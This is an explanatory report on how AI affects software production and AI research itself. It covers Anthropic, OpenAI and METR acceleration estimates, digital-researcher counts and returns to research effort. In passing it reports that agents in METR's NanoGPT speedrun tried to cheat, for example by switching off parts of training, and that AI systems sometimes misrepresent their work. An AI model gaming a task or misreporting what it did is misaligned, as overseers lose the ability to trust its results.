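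The same method suggests why the gains so far are hard to see in national statistics. If AI has raised software output by 20% to 25%, and software's share of the economy is 3%, the economy has grown by about 0.6% over several years because of it. Daniotti and colleagues' estimates were smaller still. The 2025 version of their paper, *Who is using AI to code?*, valued AI-assisted coding in the United States at $9.6 to $14.4 billion a year. With the larger productivity effects found in some randomised trials, the estimate rose to between $64 and $96 billion, or up to 0.3% of the roughly $30 trillion US economy.

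The approximation treats the sector's share of the economy as fixed, which is right only if the elasticity of demand is 1. When demand is elastic, people spend more on software as it gets cheaper, so each further gain in productivity applies to a larger share. If the sector starts at 3% of the economy, doubling its productivity adds about 2.5% to total output at an elasticity of 1.5, and about 1.8% at an elasticity of 0.5. Elasticity therefore matters far more for programmers' jobs than for total output.

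The estimate already includes some benefits to other industries. If a warehouse pays half as much for its scheduling program, that saving is counted, because the software sector's share reflects what warehouses and everyone else were spending. But cheaper software may also lead the warehouse to invest in more of it, or to reorganise its shifts in ways that weren't practical before, and the estimate leaves out most of these effects. They could be large, since Epoch AI attributes around half of the growth in American labour productivity to workers having more capital, and software is a form of capital.

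It also leaves out research, where better software could raise the growth rate permanently instead of raising output once. Epoch AI estimates that research and development adds about 0.4% a year to American productivity. If doubling the amount of software made research 10% more productive (again a guess), it would add 0.04 percentage points a year and take 50 years to add another 2%. AI research may be an exception, because better AI can do more of the research. AI that automated work across the whole economy would have a much larger effect than any gain confined to software.

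### What people would build

A program is worth building if its total value to its users covers its cost. If it costs $100,000 and is worth $500 to each user, it needs 200 users, and at half the cost it needs 100. Doubling software engineering would therefore make many programs worthwhile for a single clinic or a school's timetabling office. People already build such programs, though usually without knowing whether they will save money in the long run.

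*The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) sets out what an organisation should compare when deciding whether to buy software or build it. A buyer pays for subscriptions, integration and administration, and risks being locked in. An organisation that builds its own pays for programming, checking that the software works, moving data, hosting and maintenance, and covers the cost of failures.

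Suppose an organisation pays $1,000 a month for a subscription, or $36,000 over three years. Building a replacement would cost $58,000: $30,000 for programming, $10,000 for checking and $18,000 for maintenance. If AI halves only the programming cost, the total falls to $43,000 and the organisation should still buy. If AI halves all three costs, the total falls to $29,000 and it should build.

Malo and colleagues cite a McKinsey survey from May and June 2026 in which 32% of respondents said their organisation had skipped at least one software purchase because it could build the functionality with coding agents. The survey doesn't measure how much spending this replaced or how well the home-made tools worked. Meanwhile, purchased software's share of American investment rose, so there is no sign yet of customers abandoning software companies in large numbers. Malo and colleagues expect narrow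 tools, such as screen recorders and programs that merge PDF files, to be replaced before large, regulated or deeply integrated systems.

Old systems are a harder case. A bank might be able to replace its 1980s payment system for $15 million and save $1 million a year in maintenance, recovering the cost in 15 years. If AI halves the cost of both replacement and maintenance, the bank pays $7.5 million to save $500,000 a year, which still takes 15 years to recover. Rewriting becomes more attractive if the old system also causes losses that AI doesn't reduce, such as outages, or if AI helps more with new code than with old code. The second was true at the company that He and colleagues studied, where gains were much larger in new repositories. But someone still has to work out everything the old system does, including the exceptions that nobody wrote down.

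### Maintenance and security

Besides adding maintenance work, AI may make each program harder to maintain. Malo and colleagues cite research that found an initial gain in development speed and a lasting increase in code complexity. A clinic that builds its own booking system has to keep it working after the employee who built it leaves, and can't spread the cost across many customers as a software company does.

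Much of this new software would rely on open-source code, which anyone can use for free. A few maintainers, often volunteers, keep that code working. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026) models a "software-begets-software" effect, in which more and better existing software makes new software cheaper to write. A doubling could therefore lead to further growth. If maintainers give up, the effect reverses and new software becomes more expensive to write. Malo and colleagues describe a theoretical prediction that maintainers will get less feedback and fewer rewards when AI agents use their code on people's behalf, because users no longer deal with the project directly. It isn't clear whether dealing with AI-written contributions has already driven many maintainers away.

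The effect on security depends on how the extra work is divided between attackers and defenders. Suppose the amount of code doubles, the number of flaws per line stays the same, and both sides get twice as much done. Defenders find the same fraction of the flaws, so twice as many remain. Attackers can search twice as much code, so they also find twice as many flaws. Successful attacks could double even though neither side has gained an advantage. To prevent this, AI would have to make new code safer or help defenders more than attackers.

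Defenders have some reason to worry about the second condition. At a large firm, as Raymond and Dillon describe, a code change must pass peer review, automated tests and a security scan before release, which limits how much faster a repair can reach users. Attackers can skip most of these steps. But defenders can search their own code before they release it, and a flaw in a tool that only one clinic uses is worth little to most attackers. Having few users no longer protects a tool if thousands of such tools share the same open-source component, because a single flaw in that component would expose them all, including many whose owners don't know the component is there.

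## How much does AI speed up AI research today?

Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025, and AI probably caused most of the increase. This estimate comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR examined the company's internal data. The estimate is very uncertain, but it comes closer to measuring how much AI speeds up progress than anything the AI companies publish about their own use of AI. Their figures are often larger because they measure things that can grow much faster than progress, such as lines of code, how long agents run, or employees' impressions of their own productivity.

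### Code and output at Anthropic

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude's share of the code Anthropic merges rose from a few percent before February 2025 to over 80% by May 2026. This figure measures authorship, so it could be just as high even if engineers worked no faster.

Code per engineer at Anthropic has risen eightfold since 2024, after staying flat for the company's first four years, so AI is the obvious explanation. But Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Lines of code also overstated the gain among the GitHub developers that Demirer and colleagues studied.

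Some of the extra code was clearly useful. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold in Anthropic's API, the interface through which other programs use its models. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. But the company had long put off this kind of cleanup, presumably because it wasn't worth four years of an engineer's time.

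In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 members of its research teams how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, its best model at the time, compared with what they would have produced without AI. The question covered only projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic finds this plausible but expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

The staff's estimate may need to be discounted further. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's use of an earlier staff survey and concluded that the results provided little evidence, because of the sample size, the survey's framing, and the difficulty of judging such effects. Even if the staff were right, a fourfold gain in each person's output would at most multiply research effort by four.

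### Can Claude do the research itself?

Claude does very well at research tasks with a clear score. Each time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. Anthropic warns that these numbers don't translate into faster training in practice, because they depend on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves.

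Anthropic also had Claude agents work on the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, while the agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, using $18,000 of compute. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and the scoring method, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

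In most research, it is less clear what to try next. To test how well Claude judges this, Anthropic picked 129 moments from real sessions in which its researchers, working with Claude on open-ended problems, had gone off in an unhelpful direction. It showed various Claude models the work up to each moment and asked them for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had chosen better. Mythos Preview won 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025.

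The test used only moments when the human choice had room for improvement, so it doesn't show that Claude has better research judgement than Anthropic's staff. On a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models won only about 20% of the time. If every decision fell into one of these two groups, Claude would match the researchers overall only if about 68% of their decisions had room for improvement (0.68 × 64% + 0.32 × 20% ≈ 50%). The rise from 51% to 64% in five months is more informative, because the models were all tested on the same moments.

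Anthropic's broadest figure is that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February 2026. The company uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involvement. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the levels that matter most here:

- At AL3, AI collaborates. It can do large parts of a task under close human direction.
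- At AL4, AI leads. It can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

In August 2026, more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Anthropic's own models rated the work using Slack messages and other internal records. These ratings could easily overstate Claude's contribution, for example when a researcher made the important decision in a conversation that nobody wrote down.

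Even if the ratings are accurate, they don't measure how much faster the work gets done. Suppose the 26% refers to working time, and AI makes that part ten times as fast, doubles the speed of the 64% that is collaborative (AL3), and doesn't affect the last 10%. The work then takes 0.026 + 0.32 + 0.1 = 0.446 of the original time, a speed-up of about 2.2. If AI instead saves only a fifth of the time on the collaborative work, the speed-up is about 1.6. The result depends heavily on the time saved at AL3, which the index doesn't measure.

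The number of AI agents is clearly a poor guide to research effort. Anthropic reported that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on its most-used internal platform at any one time in August. If each did as much as a human researcher, Anthropic alone would have had more than three times the research effort of the whole field, which 80,000 Hours puts at under 10,000 people.

### What OpenAI measures

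OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour in mid-August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running, whether or not the agent succeeds. The figure therefore doesn't measure output, although Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes it as three days of "research output" for each human day. If a researcher sets three agents to work on the same bug for a day and one of them fixes it, that counts as three agent-workdays, even though she might have fixed the bug alone in an afternoon.

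Use also varied widely between people. The median researcher used more than $600 of agent time a day at OpenAI's public prices, while those at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI notes that its supply of compute had also grown significantly since 2025. That month, the company also restricted work on Astra, its most capable model, for safety and security reasons. In the week after new restrictions on August 7, compute for one kind of training on Astra-class models fell by 59%. Increases for other models offset about 85% of that decline, so researchers can evidently stay busy when they can't work on the models that matter most for progress.

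In September OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The agents still need a lot of supervision. Over the preceding six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the *successful* tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. If agents succeeded at 70% of such tasks, they would have completed fewer than 35% without help. High-level planning makes up only a minimal share of the text agents produce.

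The futurist Ramez Naam sees OpenAI's data as a reason to doubt that an intelligence explosion is near. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, he argues that AI can still automate only short chunks of the research process. That fairly describes what agents can do unaided, but success rates in the same data generally rose between January and July for tasks of several lengths. An agent that needs one correction during a six-hour task can also save a researcher most of the six hours. Naam's argument is therefore stronger against the claim that AI can replace researchers than against the claim that it speeds them up.

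OpenAI itself expects the overall pace of progress to lag behind its figures, because the tasks AI is worst at will take up a growing share of researchers' time and compute may become a tighter limit as other bottlenecks ease.

### Tests outside the companies

In July 2026 METR proposed a measure called the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an AI agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. Agents achieve more than people on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

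METR tried it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that volunteers cut the training time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes, in 82 steps. To estimate what this work would have cost, METR interviewed two of the main contributors and asked an AI model to estimate the effort behind each step. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, most of it spent on ideas that failed. At $150 an hour, that is about $2,500.

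Six AI models then worked alone on the code behind a record from March 2026, with up to $10,000 per run for compute and operating costs. Claude Opus 4.8 achieved a gain of about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%. The apparent gains of two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, were noise. METR estimates that $10,000 of human work would have produced a gain of about 4%. The models' expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300, compared with roughly $250,000 of human effort spent on the contest.

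The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the agents' ideas could in principle go into the project, though many were minor changes to settings. The agents also tried to cheat several times, for example by switching off parts of the training just before the finish.

These results look very different from the 52-fold speed-up in Anthropic's test, although both tasks were to make a language model train faster. The models differed, but the starting code probably explains much of the gap. The speedrun's code had already been through 78 records, so the easy improvements were gone. A frontier company's training code is presumably more like the speedrun's, since skilled engineers have worked on it for years and every saving is worth a lot of money.

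The speedrun didn't test agents directed by a researcher, which is how most researchers use AI. A person who discards an agent's bad ideas early might do better than either could alone, though METR's earlier trial shows this isn't guaranteed. The models are also several months old, and the human cost estimate is rough.

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on more open-ended work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). The agents did the engineering in two case studies, but the original researchers rejected both resulting papers. Two cases are too few to establish how often agents fail, but they fit the pattern in the companies' own data, where agents are much better at carrying out research than at deciding what is worth doing or when a result is good enough.

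### How a fourfold gain can shrink

Suppose coding used to take half of researchers' time, and AI makes it four times as fast. The speed-up formula then gives a multiplier on effort of 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/4), or 1.6.

The extra work produces more ideas to test, but the company has no additional chips to test them on. Some experiments have to wait, and others are less promising than those the company would have run anyway. Suppose the pace of algorithmic improvement therefore rises only with the square root of effort, so that doubling the pace takes four times the effort. Multiplying effort by 1.6 would then make algorithms improve 1.26 times as fast.

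Progress also comes from training on more chips each year, and AI that writes code doesn't make the chips arrive sooner. If half of the growth in effective compute comes from chips and half from algorithms, the fourfold gain in coding speeds up total progress by 13% (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1.26 = 1.13).

The result is larger if AI speeds up *all* research work fourfold, including decisions about what to try, but total progress still doesn't double.

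| Multiplier on | Coding is 4 times as fast | All research work is 4 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | 1.6 | 4 |
| Pace of algorithmic improvement | 1.26 | 2 |
| Total progress | 1.13 | 1.5 |

The square root and the even split are simplifying assumptions, and the real values could be higher or lower. The calculation also leaves out some obstacles. Anthropic says that human review of code has become a bottleneck, and that its employees now come up with far more ideas, tools and projects than the company can pursue. On the other hand, the researchers Forethought interviewed expected that better-designed experiments could ease the shortage of chips.

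### The pace that METR measured

METR instead looked at how fast Anthropic's models were improving, using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025 the models have gained points at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The increase could have had other causes, such as faster growth in training compute, but METR is confident that this wasn't the explanation. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI has multiplied the pace by about 1.8. Researchers were already using some AI in the baseline period, so the multiplier compared with no AI at all would be somewhat higher.

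METR's overall range for the acceleration is 1.3 to 3. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the estimate varies from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports two more caveats. The index relies on tasks with answers that are easy to check, which may be the tasks on which models improve fastest. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive than it is.

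Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify. He says many of METR's conclusions match his own, but that it is hard to say exactly how much AI is speeding up the research.

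Anthropic's earlier estimates were lower than METR's. In September 2026 it found no sustained doubling of its pace that it could attribute to AI. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, released that month, put the speed-up at a factor of 1.5 or more. A later document, for Claude Haiku 5.5, put it at 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released. METR's estimate doesn't clearly contradict the September finding, because AI caused only part of the twofold acceleration, and that part is less than a doubling.

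The unreleased models also explain part of the disagreement with Naam, who argued in September that there was no sign yet of faster AI progress. As thezvi points out, someone who looks only at public models can argue that Mythos was a one-time jump and that progress has otherwise continued at the same rate. METR's evidence for a lasting acceleration depends on data that Naam couldn't have seen.

The gap between what Anthropic's staff report and what the company achieves has widened. In informal Slack polls, employees using its most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, roughly double what they reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and one person's gain doesn't carry over to the whole company.

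But if METR is right, the assumptions behind the fourfold example are probably too pessimistic. If half of progress comes from chips, algorithms would have to improve 2.6 times as fast for AI to multiply total progress by 1.8. Under the square-root rule, that would take nearly seven times the research effort. Agents that still need frequent human help are unlikely to have added that much. More likely, extra effort produces more progress than the square-root rule implies, or the benchmarks overstate how much the models have improved.

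## Where would ten or a thousand times the research labour come from?

Hiring alone could supply ten times today's AI research labour within a few years. Staff at frontier companies have recently grown two- to threefold a year, and at that pace they would grow tenfold in two to three and a half years. A thousandfold increase would take about 10 million researchers, roughly as many people as work in all the sciences. Hiring can't supply that many, so almost all of the researchers would have to be AI systems.

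### Counting digital researchers

Chan and colleagues estimate how many such researchers one company could run. They divide the number of tokens the company can generate in a day by the number that make up one researcher's day of work. A token is a word or part of a word, and language models read and write all text as tokens. OpenAI alone has enough inference compute to generate about 10^13 tokens a day. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, models wrote an average of 5 × 10^5 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. That gives

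10^13 / (5 × 10^5) = 2 × 10^7

or 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction, so their range is 2 million to 200 million.

If the field has 10,000 human researchers, the central estimate is that OpenAI's tokens could supply the labour of 2,000 times as many. Ten times today's research effort would take about half a percent of those tokens, and a thousand times would take about half. Based on token supply alone, even a thousand-fold increase looks possible with the chips OpenAI already has.

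The method comes from *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025), in which Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 44% of its chips to run models. Those chips were equivalent to about 480,000 Nvidia H100s, enough for 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. An estimate based on the number of messages people send to ChatGPT was about 20 trillion.

Epoch AI then converted tokens into workers in two ways. The first used the speed at which people think, around 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, which implies 80 million workers. The second used the 100,000 to 1 million tokens that GPT-5 needed for software tasks that take a person an hour, which implies only 2.4 to 24 million. Combining the two methods gave a median of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. An older approach, which divides the chips' computing power by a rough estimate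 of the human brain's, gives about 100,000. That would still be enough for ten times the research effort, but a thousandfold increase would need a hundred times as many workers.

### What could shrink the number

An AI system as good as an expert researcher could easily cost more to run than today's systems, though Chan and colleagues assume it would not. In *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose and design experiments, Claude Opus 5 got better results when it used more tokens. In one setting, it had to keep generating tokens between experiments until it reached 200,000 or the current experiment finished. A company that wants expert-level work may therefore prefer fewer digital researchers who each think for longer.

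The calculation also counts only what the models write. In the RE-Bench runs, the models read about 29 million tokens on average, nearly 60 times as many as they wrote, according to figures Milkweed quotes in *Compute as People*. Much of an agent's reading is repetition. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* reports that more than 85% of agents' tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, come from text the system has already processed and stored. Rereading takes much less compute than writing, but it still takes some. If reading a token takes a twentieth as much compute as writing one, which is a guess, the estimate falls from 20 million researchers to about 5 million.

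A run of up to eight hours also may not achieve what a person would in a day. If only one run in five did, the 5 million would shrink to 1 million. OpenAI's agent-workdays have the same weakness.

A company would also have to take the compute from something else. Epoch AI's estimate from ChatGPT messages was close to its estimate from chips, which suggests that customers already use much of OpenAI's inference capacity, and their payments help to buy the next chips. Taking compute from experiments would leave the new researchers with less for their own work. Outsiders can't tell how much compute is spare. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) cites a report that OpenAI spent three times as much on training as on research compute in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate for the same year in which experiments took 90% and final training runs 10%. The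 two sources may define research differently. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that companies track how they divide compute between experiments, their own agents and customers, since public estimates based on spending miss this detail.

The table shows how the central estimate changes if expert-level researchers cost more to run, and if OpenAI gives them only a tenth of its inference compute.

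| Running cost of each researcher | All of the inference compute | A tenth of it |
|---|---|---|
| Same as today's systems | 20 million | 2 million |
| 10 times higher | 2 million | 200,000 |
| 100 times higher | 200,000 | 20,000 |

In the worst case here, 20,000 digital researchers would join 10,000 human ones, and research effort would only triple. The number of digital researchers in that case could be anywhere from 2,000 to 200,000, so research effort could grow by a factor of 1.2 to 21.

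But the worst case would improve quickly if recent trends continued. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the efficiency of running AI improves about tenfold a year and that inference compute grows 2.5-fold. At those rates, a company could run 25 times as many copies of an equally capable system each year, and 20,000 researchers would become 10 million in just under two years. Estimates of the efficiency trend vary a lot. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the price of a given level of performance has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023, partly because of better hardware. Another estimate is that algorithms alone contribute about 3.2-fold a year. At that rate, with the same growth in compute, reaching 10 million would take three years.

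There is also compute outside the leading companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, calculate that the hardware produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models. High running costs would probably delay a workforce of 10 million by a few years. It is harder to say whether those agents could replace human researchers, because an agent can run all day without doing a researcher's work.

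### More copies, faster copies and better copies

A company can use extra compute to run more copies of a system, make each copy work faster, or run a better system, and each option adds a different kind of labour.

More copies help most when the work splits into independent parts. A thousand copies can check a thousand possible causes of a bug at once. Extra copies help much less when each step depends on the one before, as when a researcher needs the result of one analysis to choose the next. A July 2026 report from Epoch AI, *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that the difficulty of dividing work among millions of digital researchers, coordinating them and recombining their results may limit progress.

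Faster copies can get through a long chain of reasoning sooner. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicted that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use 6% of its compute to run about 1 million copies that think at 50 times human speed. Multiplying the two gives the equivalent of 50 million researchers, but a single fast copy could also finish nearly a year of sequential thinking in a week, which 50 copies at human speed couldn't. It would still have to wait three months for a three-month training run, so most of the extra speed is wasted if much of a project consists of waiting.

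Better copies can make choices that weaker ones would get wrong however many there were. Cunningham and colleagues represent the trade-off between quality and quantity with

effective AI labour = C^γ × K

where C is the capability of the AI and K is the number of copies, which depends on inference compute. If γ were 2, doubling capability would be worth as much as running four times as many copies. Researchers would need a good estimate of γ to know how much a more capable model adds to the workforce, and Cunningham and colleagues list it among the quantities that still need better data.

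Under any formula of this kind, enough weak researchers can equal a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible because it would mean that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Chan and colleagues make a similar point about mediocre researchers and geniuses, and conclude that gains in capability may add more labour than simple models imply.

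The objection seems right for decisions about what to work on. If a thousand students vote on a research direction, the result may only show which idea most of them learned in the same course. This problem is probably worse for copies of one AI system, which tend to make the same mistakes because they share the same training. The objection is weaker for work whose results are easy to check. If a thousand copies each try to speed up a piece of code, the company can time every version and keep the fastest.

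A company can also use compute to improve each AI researcher instead of running more of them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that extra effective training compute can go towards fewer but smarter models instead of a larger population, and that doubling inference compute can double how long each AI researcher reasons. *TasteVal*'s results suggest that longer reasoning improves research, at least for one model on one set of tasks, but they don't show how far it can make up for a lack of good ideas.

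### Tasks that are hard to automate

Outsiders don't have a detailed list of the tasks that make up AI research, or of which ones AI can do. Anthropic has come closest to making one. According to Tadepalli, it sorted its work on models into 378 categories, weighted each by staff time and rated how far AI had automated it, but published only the totals.

The available evidence suggests that tasks are harder to automate when it is hard to tell whether they have been done well. AI can already write code and make it run faster, where tests quickly show whether it has succeeded. It has more trouble deciding which question is worth months of work, noticing that a surprising result is really an error, and judging when a finding is good enough to build on. The rejected papers in Kirgis and colleagues' case studies fit this pattern.

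Even some checkable work remains difficult for AI. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. AI systems also sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent what they did, so somebody has to check their work. If people do this, checking becomes another task that AI hasn't taken over.

But some work that seemed to need human judgement is becoming easier for AI. Chan and colleagues cite a study in which AI systems were better than experts, in some situations, at predicting which research ideas would succeed. They also describe an automated system that came up with ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference, though such workshops can have looser standards than the main conference. Forethought's interviewees expected AI to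 improve the design of experiments, and Anthropic's agents have already designed their own experiments for one safety project.

Experts therefore disagree about what the remaining human work will look like. Of the observers Toner and colleagues describe, those who expect an intelligence explosion can point to tasks that AI couldn't do a year ago and now does routinely. Those who compare AI to the spreadsheet can accept this and still expect a few hard-to-automate tasks to limit overall progress. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* warns that such tasks could cancel most of the benefit of even a hundredfold speed-up elsewhere.

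The speed-up formula would exaggerate the effect of these tasks, because researchers with almost unlimited help on the other tasks can change how they work. For example, they can run many quick checks instead of thinking hard about which one to run.

### Combining the workforce with the tasks it can do

Tadepalli's model allows for this kind of adjustment and separates two ways AI can improve. *Efficiency* is how much research work a unit of compute can do on tasks AI has already learned, so increasing it amounts to having a larger digital workforce. *Capability* is the share of research tasks AI can do at all, so increasing it leaves fewer tasks that only people can do. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI automation affects the economy, makes much the same distinction for labour in general.

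Let L be the number of human researchers, X the number of digital ones and α the share of tasks that AI can do. While there are enough digital researchers for people to leave all the automated tasks to them, total research effort is

R = [α^(1/σ) × X^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − α)^(1/σ) × L^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Tadepalli uses 0.61, the value in *GATE*.

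Research effort therefore can't exceed L + X, the whole workforce, even if AI can do every task. It also can't exceed L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ)), however many digital researchers there are, because people have to do the tasks AI can't.

Suppose AI can do half the tasks and its labour is unlimited. All the human researchers can then work on the other half and get twice as much of it done. If the mix of tasks is fixed, research effort would double. At σ = 0.61 it could rise by a factor of up to 5.9, because extra work on the automated half partly makes up for the shortage of human work.

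The next table applies the model to the workforce estimates above, assuming 10,000 human researchers and σ = 0.61.

| Digital researchers | Highest possible multiplier on effort | Share of tasks AI must do for 10 times | Share for 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 3 | Impossible | Impossible |
| 200,000 | 21 | 69% | Impossible |
| 2 million | 201 | 61% | Impossible |
| 20 million | 2,001 | 60% | 96% |
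| Unlimited | No limit | 59% | 93% |

A tenfold increase in research labour is possible with a modest digital workforce that can do about two thirds of the tasks. Going from 200,000 digital researchers to 20 million hardly lowers the share of tasks they must be able to do. A thousandfold increase needs both a workforce near Chan and colleagues' central estimate and AI that can do nearly all the tasks.

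These shares depend heavily on σ, which nobody has measured well for AI research. At σ = 0 the mix of tasks is fixed, and even with unlimited AI labour the shares are 90% and 99.9%, as in the speed-up formula. At σ = 0.83, the top of Tadepalli's range, they are 32% and 69%. Demirer and colleagues' estimate of 0.25, for the steps from writing code to releasing software, would give 82% and 99.4%. If AI research is more like that process than like the wider economy, the table is too optimistic.

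Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon to estimate how fast the human share of the work is shrinking. The horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI model has a 50% chance of completing. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every task shorter than the horizon. Based on the lengths of 96 tasks in METR's test, each doubling of the horizon removes about 60% of the work that only people can do.

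On these figures, two doublings would reduce the human share from 41%, which is low enough for a tenfold increase, to about 7%, which is low enough for a thousandfold one. At the rate METR measured for 2023 to 2025, a doubling every 131 days, that would take about nine months. At the low end of Tadepalli's range for the distribution of task lengths, it would take five doublings, or nearly two years.

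Even the longer estimate may be too short. METR measured task lengths by timing skilled people, which is expensive for tasks that take months, so its test probably contains fewer long tasks than real research does. And when AI completes a task only half the time, a person may still need to check whether each attempt succeeded.

The digital workforce would have to grow too. A thousandfold increase needs at least a hundred times as many digital researchers as a tenfold one, but at 25-fold growth a year their number would rise only about tenfold in nine months. So if AI labour is scarce when AI can first do most research tasks, the cost of running it could hold research back for longer than the tasks that still need humans. Tadepalli's simulations of whether progress could keep accelerating are consistent with this, since efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80% of them.

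The model leaves out the shortage of experimental compute, which could make the extra labour less useful. It also leaves out some benefits of better AI. If a system chose research directions better than any person, Tadepalli would count this as greater efficiency at that task, as though the company had hired more people to do it. So in the model, enough first-year students could still replace Radford at any single task.

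## Would ten times the effort bring ten times the progress?

Ten times the research effort would probably not bring ten times the progress unless the extra researchers also had extra chips. With the same computing power, AI algorithms would more plausibly improve two to five times as fast, although one estimate from historical data implies 25 times. For a thousandfold increase in effort, assumptions that look reasonable give speedups ranging from twofold to almost 16,000-fold, so they barely narrow down the answer.

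### The progress equation

Chan and colleagues model the improvement of AI software with an equation that economists commonly use for innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is software quality, which researchers usually measure by algorithmic efficiency, and t is time, so dA/dt is the speed at which A rises. E is research effort. The exponent λ (lambda) determines how much faster progress gets when effort increases. The exponent β (beta) determines how much harder improvements become as the software gets better.

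People who discuss the pace of AI progress usually have a growth rate in mind, such as efficiency doubling every so many months. Dividing both sides by A gives that rate:

growth rate = E^λ / A^β

If β is 1, a team of constant size needs twice as long for each doubling as for the one before, because it has already used up the easier ideas. AI companies have avoided this slowdown by adding researchers and chips every year.

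To see what λ does, hold A fixed and change only the effort. Multiplying E by ten multiplies the growth rate by 10^λ.

| λ | Ten times the effort | A thousand times the effort |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.5 times the progress | 16 times |
| 0.7 | 5 times | 126 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| 1.4 | 25 times | 15,800 times |

These multipliers apply only to algorithmic progress. If half of all progress comes from adding chips, and chips are still added at the usual rate, a multiplier of 2.5 on algorithmic progress becomes 1.75 on total progress, and 25 becomes 13.

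They also apply only at the moment effort rises. As A grows, ideas get harder to find, so the speed-up fades unless effort keeps growing too. Better AI could supply that growth, but whether it would supply enough depends on the returns to research effort, r = λ/β.

### Why the estimates lie so far apart

A λ below 1 means that adding researchers makes each one less productive, for instance because ten teams looking for a better order in which to present training text will sometimes find the same one. A λ above 1 means that each new researcher makes the others more productive, for instance by building tools that everyone uses. That can happen in a small field, but it is unlikely to continue through a thousandfold expansion. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu assume that λ is at most 1.

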